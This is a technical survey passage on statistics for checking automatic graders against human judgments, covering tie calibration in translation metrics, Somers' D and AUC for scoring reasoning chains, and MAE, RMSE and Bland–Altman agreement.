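Grader C marks 13 pairs as ties, including all three that humans tied. Its orderings are all correct, but they cover only 15 of the 25 pairs that humans ordered. Grader B gets no ties right, and its precision and recall for orderings are both 0.80. Someone who needs to avoid false claims of a difference might prefer C, but its missing orderings would worry anyone trying to pick the better of two outputs.

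### Tie calibration

Pairwise accuracy creates a new difficulty. A grader that produces long decimals almost never gives an exact tie, so it gets nearly every human tie wrong, even if it scores two perfect translations 0.912 and 0.911. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two outputs as tied whenever the grader's scores differ by no more than a threshold, ε. A procedure they call tie calibration finds the threshold for each grader:

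1. Count the five kinds of pair using the grader's scores as they stand, which amounts to a threshold of 0.
2. List all pairs in order of the difference between the grader's two scores, from smallest to largest. Each difference in the list is a candidate threshold.
3. Go down the list and turn each pair into a tie by the grader. If people also tied the pair, it moves to $t_{hg}$; if not, it moves to $t_g$. Recompute the accuracy after each new candidate threshold.
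4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

Suppose that people score four translations 0, 0, −1 and −5, and a grader scores them 0.90, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0, the grader gets five of the six pairs right and misses the tie between the first two translations. A threshold of 0.02 ties these two and makes all six pairs right, so the procedure picks it. A threshold of 0.05 also ties the second and third translations, which is wrong, and each further step turns another correct ordering into a false tie.

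In the three-grader example, the best threshold is 0 for all three graders, so calibration leaves their accuracies unchanged.

Turning a reversed pair into a false tie doesn't change pairwise accuracy, because the verdict is wrong either way. Calibration therefore suits this statistic better than some others. Under the 2013 variant, which ignores ties, calibration could improve a grader's result just by turning its reversed pairs into ties.

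Sorting the pairs is the slowest step, and its running time grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ outputs. If evaluators compare only translations of the same source text, the English–German data contain 120,000 pairs, which are easy to sort. Pooling all 18,000 translations gives 169 million pairs. Deutsch and colleagues found that a random tenth of the pairs is enough. Over 30 repetitions, the estimated threshold was off by at most 0.0025 and the accuracy by less than 0.0001.

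The best threshold also helps users interpret a grader's scale. On the English–German data, it was 0.11 for COMET-22, 4 points for GEMBA-GPT-4 and 15 points for the older GEMBA-GPT-3.5, and smaller differences between two translations' scores meant little. On the Chinese–English data, the ties that the threshold created for Metric-X were mostly between high-scoring translations, probably because most human ties are between perfect translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that a better procedure might first find the score above which a translation counts as perfect for a grader, then calibrate the threshold on the remaining pairs.

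The procedure assumes that a given difference in scores means the same thing anywhere on the grader's scale. Deutsch and colleagues also tried relative differences, but this changed the results little. The ties also do not form consistent groups. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 is tied with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not tied with each other.

### How the rankings change

The table shows some of the 18 graders that Deutsch and colleagues ranked on the English–German data, with ranks in brackets. They added the constant grader, which ties every pair, as a baseline.

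| Grader | Pairs tied by grader | $\tau_b$ | 2010 variant | Pairwise accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| GEMBA-GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 0.209 (8) | −0.344 (14) | 0.545 (15) |
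| Constant | 100% | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

The graders that give many ties change rank the most. They fall almost to the bottom under the 2010 variant, but their negative values do not mean that they usually put translations in the wrong order. Breaking all of MaTESe's ties at random raises its value from −0.459 to about 0.15, because around half of the tied pairs become concordant and the rest are penalized no more than before. Doing the same for COMET-22 raises its value by only about 0.005, because it has so few ties. GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe rise to the top under $\tau_b$, partly because undefined values are left out of the averages.

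Calibrated accuracy places these two graders in between, but all the graders score close together. The constant grader gets 0.534, which is the share of pairs that people tied, and the best grader is only 7 percentage points higher. Calibration can always bring a grader up to the constant grader's score by setting the threshold high enough to tie every pair. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, where many translations had perfect human scores, all the graders fell between 0.680 and 0.689. An accuracy of 0.68 there is worse than 0.60 on the 2022 English–German data, so these values are not comparable across data sets with different shares of ties.

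### Tuning on the test data

Tie calibration uses the same human scores to choose the threshold and to evaluate the grader. This is normally a serious fault in machine learning, because a model tuned on its test data scores better on that data than it will on new data.

Deutsch and colleagues tested whether thresholds carry over from one year's data to the next, using the grader BLEURT-20 and the WMT data from 2021 and 2022. For English–German, the best threshold differed by 0.03 between the two years, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2 percent (relative). For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer. The best threshold was close to 0 in 2021, so there was almost never a reason to predict a tie, but it was much larger in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because the share of human ties rose from 23 to 41 percent.

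They accept that stable thresholds would be desirable, but argue that graders can be compared fairly without them. They treat the threshold as an unknown property of the grader on a particular data set, and give every grader the best value for that data. They cite a precedent in speech translation, where evaluators have used the ideal division of the test set into sentences to compare systems fairly. They say they know of no way to prove that their method is fairer, and support it with experiments and the argument that it avoids the known faults of the alternatives.

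*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) showed that some graders benefit more than others from tuning the tie threshold, the largest score difference that counts as a tie. A grader with continuous scores can have almost any share of ties, depending on the threshold. When a grader uses only a few distinct scores, pairs with identical scores stay tied at any threshold, and raising the threshold increases the share of ties in large jumps.

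To measure the effect, Perrella and colleagues took two graders with discrete scores, MaTESe and a later GPT-4 grader called GEMBA-MQM, and added random noise to their scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. A fair statistic should therefore rank the noisy copies no higher than the originals. They then varied the share of human ties in the 2023 Chinese–English data by removing tied or untied pairs. When human ties were rare, the noisy copies did much better than the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last. The best tie threshold for the original graders stayed at 0 until people tied 39 percent of pairs, while the thresholds for the continuous graders adjusted across the whole range of tie shares.

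The advantage comes from how pairwise accuracy counts ties. Breaking a grader's ties at random turns, on average, half of its false ties ($t_g$) into correct orderings but loses all its correct ties ($t_{hg}$). Expected accuracy therefore rises if $t_g/2 > t_{hg}$, which means fewer than a third of the grader's ties are correct. Only 3 of Grader C's 13 ties are correct, so adding tiny random noise to its scores would raise its expected accuracy from 18/28 to 20/28, or 0.714, level with Grader B. Calibration can then only help the noisy copy, because a threshold slightly larger than the noise restores the original ties whenever those are better.

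Choosing the threshold on separate data does not fully solve this. When Perrella and colleagues calibrated on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, continuous graders ranked higher if the two parts had similar shares of human ties and lower if the shares differed greatly. Perrella and colleagues still prefer separate data to tuning on the test set, but suggest it might be better to study what differences in a grader's scores mean and fix the range for ties in advance.

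*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers to research questions, instead picks the threshold at which the grader's share of ties comes closest to the human share. This uses less information from the test data than picking the threshold with the highest accuracy, since it depends only on how many pairs people judged tied and not on which ones. But a grader with few distinct scores may be unable to match the human share.

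### Small differences count as much as large ones

Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness as Kendall's τ, because swapping two nearly equal outputs lowers the score as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. Calibration reduces this problem only for the grader's scores, since any difference in human scores, however small, still counts as real.

Deutsch himself has since made this objection. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) built artificial graders from the human error annotations for English–German translations in 2024. Each grader detected one category of error perfectly and ignored all others. Across these graders, pairwise accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors in the grader's category, but only 0.30 with the average penalty that people gave for such an error.

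For example, people marked 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of 0.14 points, and 39 "non-translations", outputs so bad that each carried a penalty of 25 points. The systems lost nearly four times as many points in total to non-translations as to punctuation errors. Yet the punctuation detector had the third highest accuracy, 0.526, while the non-translation detector had 0.431, barely above the 0.429 of a constant grader. This is because punctuation errors affect the order of many more pairs than non-translations do. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants a grader to catch the worst outputs.

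Dilanni and Deutsch also treated two further rounds of human annotation of the 2023 English–German data as graders. Calibrated accuracy ranked them only fifth and eighth, behind several automatic graders. Pairwise Difference Pearson, the alternative they propose, correlates the sizes of the score differences and ranked them first and second. If people judge translations better than programs do, the Pearson ranking is more plausible. The human scores may also be at the disadvantage that Perrella and colleagues found, because MQM totals take relatively few distinct values and so leave calibration little to adjust.

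### Current practice

WMT has kept the method despite the objections. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used calibrated pairwise accuracy as the official statistic for single translations, comparing only translations of the same source text. To their surprise, the language model GPT-4.1 tied for first place at ranking whole systems but came 18th for single translations, with an average accuracy of 0.489. The far simpler chrF, which counts shared character sequences, scored higher, at 0.554. Lavie and colleagues suggest harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages as possible causes, and call for further analysis.

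The treatment of ties may partly explain this. A baseline that saw only the source text gave all translations of it the same score. Its average accuracy was 0.193, so people tied only about 19 percent of the pairs. Most annotators that year had used a slider from 0 to 100 instead of counting errors. When human ties are this rare, a grader that returns a few round numbers will get most of its ties wrong, and no threshold can break those ties.

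Other evaluations treat ties differently. The speech translation conference IWSLT specifies $\tau_b$ for single outputs on its *Speech Translation Metrics track* page. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) follows IWSLT, but also uses test sets that pair each correct translation with an incorrect one. For these it computes pairwise accuracy and counts every tie as wrong, which is reasonable because one translation in each pair is always better. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), from a competition for graders of language-model answers, counts a tie as correct only if people also gave a tie, and reports the result beside Spearman's coefficient and a tie-adjusted τ. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites the findings of Perrella and colleagues as a reason to avoid the question of ties, and compares only whole systems,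 whose average scores are rarely equal.

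## Somers' D and its use for scoring chains of reasoning

People often give two outputs the same label without judging them equally good. If they only mark whether an answer contains an error, all faulty answers get the same label, though some are far worse than others. Pairwise accuracy with ties treats these answers as equally good, so a grader unfairly loses credit for ranking them. Somers' D, which Robert H. Somers introduced in the *American Sociological Review* in 1962, leaves out pairs that humans tied. Since 2022, several research groups have used it to validate graders of step-by-step reasoning.

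### Definition and direction

Somers' D is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs that people did not tie:

$$D = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d + t_g}$$

As before, $t_g$ counts the pairs that only the grader ties. Such a pair adds nothing to the numerator but stays in the denominator, so it counts as half right. $(1+D)/2$ is therefore the share of pairs that the grader would be expected to order correctly if it broke its ties by tossing a coin.

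WMT used this formula from 2014 to 2016, so the three graders get the same values as before: 1.00 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.60 for C. B is now ahead of C, whereas C was ahead under $\tau_b$.

Unlike the correlations in the earlier sections, D changes if the grader and the people swap places. The formula above is D(grader | human), which measures how well the grader orders the outputs that people told apart. The reverse, D(human | grader), divides by the number of pairs that the grader did not tie, so it measures how reliable the grader's orderings are without penalizing it for ties. A and B keep their values, but C rises from 0.60 to 15/15 = 1.00 because it never puts a pair in the wrong order. According to the help page for *somers_d()*, a function for the statistical language R, $\tau_b$ is the geometric mean of the two versions. For C this is √(0.60 × 1.00) = 0.775, which is high because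 one of the two versions ignores the pairs that C tied.

A paper that reports "Somers' D" without a direction is therefore ambiguous, and software packages compute different directions by default. SciPy's Python function *somersd* treats the first list of scores as the independent variable, so entering the human scores first gives D(grader | human). The R function *SomersDelta* (Signorell) does the opposite by default, so the same lists in the same order give D(human | grader). Its help page labels this default "column dependent", but a few lines later describes the row variable as the dependent one. Running Grader C's scores through the software shows which direction it computes, since one direction gives 0.60 and the other gives 1.00.

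*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical case where $\tau_b$ and Somers' D disagree. The goal was to pick the best of about four answers to each of 4,000 prompts for use as training data. Language models graded the answers in several formats, including an accept-or-reject verdict, a rating from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100. For these three formats, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the grader, $\tau_b$ was highest for the verdict (0.548) and lowest for the 0-to-100 score (0.515). The order was reversed for Somers' D and for the rate at which the top-scored answer was actually the best, which was 0.505 for the verdict and 0.607 for the 0-to-100 score.

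The reason is that the accept-or-reject verdict left several answers tied for first place in 78 percent of prompts, so the selection program had to choose at random. Suppose the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and the grader accepts a and b. Then $\tau_b$ is 0.82 and D is 0.67, but the program picks answer a only half the time. Gondara and colleagues recommend D, $\tau_a$ or the rate of correct first choices for checking such a grader. The evidence for D is weakened because the "true" scores came from GPT-4, not from people, and because the models trained on the selected answers showed no reliable difference between formats.

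### Yes-or-no labels and the AUC

When people give only a yes-or-no label, D is another form of the AUC, a statistic common in medicine and machine learning. Suppose that people label each item good or bad and a grader gives it a score. Turning the score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off to pass more good items tends to pass more bad ones too. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good items passed against the share of bad items passed, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. A grader that scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every good item above every bad item has an AUC of 1.

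With a yes-or-no label, the pairs that people did not tie are exactly the pairs of one good and one bad item. If there are $T = n_c + n_d + t_g$ of them,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n_c + t_g/2}{T} = \frac{n_c + (T - n_c - n_d)/2}{T} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{n_c - n_d}{2T} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

and so $D = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, lists the AUC among several well-known quantities that can be defined through Somers' D and two related parameters.

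In the three-grader example, people passed items 6, 7 and 8 and failed the other five, which makes 15 pairs of one passed and one failed item. Grader B orders 12 of them correctly, reverses one and ties two, so its D is 11/15 = 0.733 and its AUC is 13/15 = 0.867. Grader C orders all 15 correctly, so its D is 1.00. C overtakes B again because reducing the human scores to pass or fail removes the ten pairs that C failed to order, each of which consists of two passed items or two failed ones.

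Grader A also gets 1.00, although with the cut-off at 4 it passes two items that people failed. D and the AUC depend only on the order of the scores, so a value of 1.00 shows that some cut-off would separate good items from bad, but not that the chosen one does. D does take the cut-off into account if both the human label and the grader's verdict are yes or no. As the slides *On the central role of Somers' D* explain, it is then a difference between two proportions, here the share of good items that the grader passes minus the share of bad items that it passes. With the cut-off at 4, A passes all three good items and two of the five bad ones, so its D drops to 1 − 0.4 = 0.60.

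Yes-or-no labels also limit how high $\tau_b$ can go. Grader A separates the passes from the fails perfectly, but its $\tau_b$ with the pass-fail labels is only 0.775 because it gives different scores to items that share a label. If a share $p$ of a large number of items is faulty and the grader never ties, $\tau_b$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$. This limit is 0.71 when half the items are faulty and 0.31 when 5 percent are. D can reach 1 in both cases, which makes it easier to compare a grader's success on common and rare errors.

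### Three graders of reasoning

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites this ceiling as the reason for preferring D to Kendall's correlation. The paper validates graders of reasoning chains, the steps that a language model writes out to justify an answer. A model can reach the right answer through faulty steps, so checking the answer is not enough. ROSCOE is a set of 18 automatic scores that measure, for example, how closely each step matches the text of the problem, whether steps repeat or contradict one another, and whether the language is fluent.

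The team tested ROSCOE on two kinds of data. For the first, they damaged some correct chains from existing data sets, for instance by removing a step or changing an arithmetic operation, and labeled each chain by whether it had been damaged. On six such data sets, the best ROSCOE scores had D values from 0.79 to 1.00, compared with 0.28 to 0.51 for the best older graders, such as BERTScore. For the second kind, five experts marked errors in chains written by language models. The best D values on these five data sets ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, so real errors were evidently harder to detect than artificial ones.

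*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treated a chain as an informal proof. Its grader, ReCEval, checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it brings the reader closer to the answer, then gives the chain the score of its worst step. On damaged chains from EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with written-out deductions, ReCEval raised D from 0.62 to 0.89 for invented facts and from 0.22 to 0.39 for swapped ones. On the experts' ratings of overall quality in the ROSCOE data, D rose less, from 0.28 to 0.36 for school mathematics problems and from 0.20 to 0.22 for questions about a paragraph.

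He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, used GPT-4 instead of specially trained models to rate each chain from 1 to 5. Their SocREval instructions told GPT-4 to answer the question itself, then analyse the chain, then rate it. They compared these ratings with the experts' overall ratings of 756 chains from four of the ROSCOE data sets. They specify that the human score is the independent variable in D.

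| Grader | GSM8K (school mathematics) | e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | DROP (questions about a paragraph) | Cosmos QA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, best score | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| ReCEval, best score | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, plain instructions | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, SocREval instructions | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

On the mathematics problems, a D of 0.82 means that SocREval would order 91 percent of the pairs as the experts did if its own ties were split evenly. For Cosmos QA, the figure is 71 percent. These graders and the models they graded are now old, so the numbers are useful mainly as a record of how researchers used the statistic.

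### Reporting the best of several variants

ROSCOE and ReCEval each produce several scores for a chain. Prasad and colleagues computed D for every variant and reported the highest, separately for each type of error. Golovneva and colleagues also took the highest value over error types, after excluding correlations that were not statistically significant. These figures overstate what a user would get when grading new chains, because the user has no labels for finding the best variant.

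The highest D among several variants of a grader can be fairly high by chance alone. If 20 of 200 chains contain an error and a grader has ten variants that score at random, independently of one another, the D of a single variant averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.21. With only five faulty chains, the highest averages about 0.40. Real variants resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but a grader with many variants still has an advantage over BERTScore, which has one.

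Choosing the most favourable error type has an even clearer effect. In the ROSCOE results for GSM8K, the highest D for any error type is 0.64. He et al. report a D of only 0.32 for the best ROSCOE score when it is compared with the experts' overall rating of the same kind of chains.

SocREval's result is less open to this objection. He et al. compared one fixed set of SocREval instructions with the best variants of ROSCOE and ReCEval on each data set, which favoured those two methods. They also reworded the instructions five times, and the average D over the four data sets stayed at 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In general, the simplest remedy is to choose the variant using one part of the labelled chains and report its D on the rest.

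### Later tests

Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, still used D to compare a new grader, MarODE, with ROSCOE and ReCEval. They had five language models write chains about 8,600 political claims, then damaged each chain with up to six alterations, drawn from 14 kinds. They gave chains with more alterations lower quality labels. MarODE had a D of 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the average ROSCOE score and less than 0.05 for ReCEval.

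Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE had been tuned to the particular kinds of damage in its own tests. That is plausible, but the two sets of tests also label chains differently. The original tests compared damaged chains with intact ones. Many pairs in the new tests differ by only one alteration out of six, which makes them harder to order, so the values of D are not directly comparable. The paper also reports a 235 to 279 percent increase in D for MarODE over the average ROSCOE score. The largest increase is from 0.07 to 0.26, or from 53 to 63 percent of pairs ordered correctly.

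The older graders also did poorly when three experts rated 600 chains from four existing benchmarks. On GSM8K, D was −0.03 for the average ROSCOE score, 0.05 for ReCEval and 0.19 for MarODE. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning, ReCEval did better than MarODE (0.26 against 0.23). The chains were meant to serve as high-quality reference data, so their quality may have varied little, which tends to lower any correlation.

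*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 732 chains of reasoning about code, which experts had labelled as correct or incorrect. ReCEval and SocREval often performed close to chance. The team's own grader, VERA, which can search the web to check technical claims, improved the AUC by up to 0.26, equivalent to a gain of 0.52 in Somers' D.

### Finding the faulty step

A grader can get a high D on whole chains without finding the faulty steps. Suppose there are ten chains of four steps, and five of them have an error in step 3. The grader gives a low score to step 2 in each of those five chains and a high score to every other step. If each chain gets the score of its worst step, all the faulty chains score lower than all the sound ones and D is 1.00. But the grader has flagged the wrong step in every faulty chain, so a developer who used its scores to correct the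 chains would rewrite the wrong steps.

To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the steps that the grader flags with human labels for individual steps. A common measure is F1, which combines the precision and recall of the flagged steps. The grader in this example has an F1 of 0. Suppose a second grader flags the right step in all five faulty chains, but also flags one sound step in each of two sound chains. Its F1 is 0.83. If every flagged step gets the same low score, its D for whole chains is 0.60, which is lower than the first grader's D even though the first grader never finds an error.

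Experts labeled both individual steps and whole chains in the ROSCOE data. For the comparison with the graders, He and colleagues gave each chain the label of its worst step, as the two earlier teams had, on the principle that a chain is only as good as its weakest step.

This principle suits the labels better than it suits the grader's scores, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 1,069 cases in which a grader had misjudged a chain of reasoning about code, and used GPT-5.2 to classify the causes. One cause was the way graders combine step scores. ReCEval takes the lowest, so one misjudged step can give a correct chain a low score. Another grader, CaSE, takes the average, so several good steps can outweigh a fatal error. About three quarters of the cases with this cause were false alarms, in which a correct chain got a low score. People checked 65 of GPT-5.2's 1,069 diagnoses and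 accepted 61.

When faulty steps are rare, D and F1 can disagree even if both are computed on single steps. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are faulty. One grader flags 18 of the faulty steps and 49 sound ones, and another flags 12 faulty steps and five sound ones. D is 0.85 for the first grader and 0.59 for the second, but F1 is 0.41 for the first and 0.65 for the second. D compares the rates at which a grader flags faulty and sound steps, and the first grader flags only 5% of the 980 sound steps. Its F1 is low because its 49 false alarms far outnumber the 18 errors it found. Someone who has to check every flagged step by hand would probably prefer the second grader.

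Published comparisons do not always show such a conflict. He and colleagues also reduced the experts' ratings of whole chains to two classes, 5 and anything lower, and computed nine statistics. The SocREval instructions beat the plain ones on all nine, so the choice of statistic hardly matters here. D was 0.51 against 0.37, and F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.75 against 0.64.

Step-level F1 can also be the grader itself instead of the agreement statistic. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial reasoning, scores a chain by how well its steps match those of a reference solution. One version of this step-matching F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with experts' ratings of the reasoning process. The correlation compares rankings of whole chains, so it doesn't measure how often the method locates an error.

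Reporting F1 for error detection also requires a cut-off, but calculating D does not. Golovneva and colleagues found that ROSCOE's scores often separated damaged chains from intact ones effectively within a single data set, but the level that separated them varied between data sets. A cut-off of about 0.95 on one of the scores detected repeated steps in EntailmentBank. In EQASC, a set of explanations for common-sense questions, the same cut-off would have marked almost every chain as repetitive, including the intact ones.

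## MAE, RMSE and the distance from human scores

A teacher who hands back marks from an automatic grader needs the grader's 4 to mean the same as a person's 4. Correlation and Somers' D cannot check this, which is why the lenient Grader A gets a perfect 1.00 on both. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) measure the distance itself. For $n$ outputs with human scores $z_i$ and grader scores $x_i$,

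$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - z_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - z_i)^2}$$

MAE and RMSE are both measured in points on the rating scale, and 0 means the grader matches the human scores exactly. Using either one assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of human ratings.

RMSE squares each error, so large errors count for more. One error of four points adds as much to the sum as sixteen errors of one point. Suppose one grader is a point off on each of eight outputs, while another is exactly right on seven and four points off on the eighth. The first grader has the higher MAE (1 against 0.5), but the second has the higher RMSE (1.41 against 1). RMSE is the better guide if one badly wrong mark does more harm than several slightly wrong ones, and MAE is better if the harm grows in proportion to the error.

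When people disagree, the score that minimizes MAE can also differ from the one that minimizes RMSE. If 60 percent of people would give an output a 1 and the rest would give it a 5, a grader minimizes its expected absolute error by answering 1, the median, and its expected squared error by answering 2.6, the mean, although nobody would give that score.

The table adds a grader that gives every item a 3, the human average, to the three-grader example.

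| Grader | MAE | RMSE | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.856 |
| C | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.861 |
| Always 3 | 1.25 | 1.50 | undefined |

By RMSE, the grader with the perfect correlation is no better than one that ignores the items altogether.

### Why error and correlation disagree

A short derivation explains this result. The mean of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. For the errors $x_i - z_i$, the mean is $\bar x - \bar z$ and the variance is $s_x^2 + s_z^2 - 2 r s_x s_z$, where $s_x$ and $s_z$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores (dividing by $n$) and $r$ is Pearson's correlation. Rearranging the variance gives

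$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\bar x - \bar z)^2 + (s_x - s_z)^2 + 2 s_x s_z (1 - r)$$

Squared error can come from three sources: the grader is too lenient or too strict on average, it spreads its scores too widely or too narrowly, or its scores don't fall on a straight line when plotted against the human scores. Pearson's coefficient measures only the third.

| Grader | Difference of means | Difference of spreads | Imperfect correlation | Mean squared error |
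|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

All of A's error comes from its use of the scale, and nearly all of B's comes from how it orders the items. The constant grader has the same total error as A because its scores have no spread. An evaluator who sees only the RMSE cannot distinguish a grader that ranks the items perfectly from one that gives them all the same score.

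Choi, Park and colleagues make a related distinction in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). They use a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the quality behind each rating. They then compare language-model graders with people on two measures: how much quality separates the lowest rating from the highest, and how far the grader's distribution of estimated quality lies from the human one. They diagnose a grader as systematically too lenient or too strict if it matches people on the first measure but not on the second.

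### Correlation is not agreement

The classic argument against using correlation to measure agreement comes from medicine. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, considered when doctors can replace one measuring device with another. In their example, 17 people breathed out as hard as they could into a large flow meter and a small one. The two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.94, but one person's readings differed by about 80 litres per minute, far too much for clinical use.

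Bland and Altman argue that a high correlation is almost guaranteed in such a study. Two devices designed to measure the same quantity will give related readings, and researchers usually test them over a wide range, which by itself raises the correlation. In the flow-meter data, the correlation was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 for readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above.

Bland and Altman recommend subtracting one reading from the other for each person and reporting the mean difference and its standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95 percent of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The ends of this range are the limits of agreement. When they compared two flow meters, the mean difference was only −2 litres per minute, but the limits were −80 and +76. Whether such limits are acceptable depends on how the measurements will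 be used, and ideally the investigator decides this before collecting the data.

The same calculation works for graders. Grader B's scores average 0.125 points below the human scores, with limits of agreement of about −1.8 and +1.5. The limits would be misleading for Grader A because its error depends on the quality of the item. Bland and Altman advise plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. For A, this plot would show the error falling from 2.4 points on the worst items to 0 on the best. A teacher would want to know that the leniency benefits only the weaker students, which neither MAE nor RMSE can show.

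### Correcting a grader's scale

An error that comes from the scale is easy to remove. The evaluator collects human scores for a separate batch of outputs, fits a straight line that predicts them from the grader's scores, and applies the line to all later grader scores. Grader A's scores are an exact linear function of the human scores, so two outputs with different human scores would be enough to fit the line. Subtracting 3 from each of Grader A's scores and dividing by 0.4 reduces its RMSE from 1.50 to 0.

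This does not help Grader B much. A rising line preserves the order of the scores, so B's reversed pairs, such as items 5 and 6, stay reversed. Even the line that best fits these eight items, 0.29 plus 0.94 times the score, only lowers B's RMSE from 0.79 to 0.78, and it raises the MAE from 0.625 to 0.65. The best line for Grader C turns every 1 into a 2 and every 5 into a 4.67, which lowers its RMSE much more, from 1.12 to 0.76, slightly below B's.

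The lowest RMSE that a linear correction can achieve is $s_z\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $s_z$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $r$ is the grader's Pearson correlation with them. If each grader's scores are corrected with their best-fitting line, RMSE and Pearson therefore rank the graders identically, as long as all the correlations are positive. When RMSE and Pearson rank two graders differently, which grader to choose depends largely on whether anyone will correct the scores before using them. The formula gives the best case, since a line fitted to a small separate batch will be less accurate.

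Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated graders of exam responses by adding random errors to known true scores. Their worst graders had an RMSE of 0.74 points, equal to the standard deviation of the true scores, so giving every response the average score would have produced the same RMSE. Yet these graders' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores. Moving each score halfway towards the mean would cut the RMSE to about 0.52.

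As a side effect, correcting with the best line gives the scores a standard deviation of only $r$ times the human one, so a grader with a correlation of 0.5 ends up with half the human spread. It will then rarely give very high or very low marks, which makes it harder to find the best or worst outputs using a fixed cut-off.

### Calibrating a language model to individual people

A more elaborate correction can also use information that the grader's overall score leaves out. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to rate conversations in which an AI system helped a user with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The main question was how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered the same question and eight narrower ones, about qualities such as conciseness and citation quality. A small neural network then used GPT-3.5's answer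 probabilities to predict each annotator's rating. The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real conversations and on simulated ones held out from training.

| Grader | RMSE, simulated | Pearson, simulated | RMSE, real | Pearson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating | 0.82 | undefined | 0.82 | undefined |
| GPT-3.5, most probable rating | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.11 |
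| GPT-3.5, average over its probabilities | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated, satisfaction question only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated, all nine questions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's direct ratings correlated weakly with the human ratings, but were further from them than a constant rating would have been. Calibrating the answer to the satisfaction question brought the error just below that of the constant rating. It could do little more because that answer contained so little information. The large improvement came from the other eight questions.

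The RMSE and correlation for all nine questions are hard to reconcile. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.82, a correlation of 0.40 implies an RMSE of at least 0.75, even after the best linear correction. An RMSE of 0.40 would need a correlation of about 0.88. Hashemi and colleagues write that their method explains about three quarters of the variance in human ratings, which follows from the RMSE, but a correlation of 0.40 implies only 16 percent. Both statistics show an improvement, but its size is uncertain because they cannot both describe the same pool of ratings.

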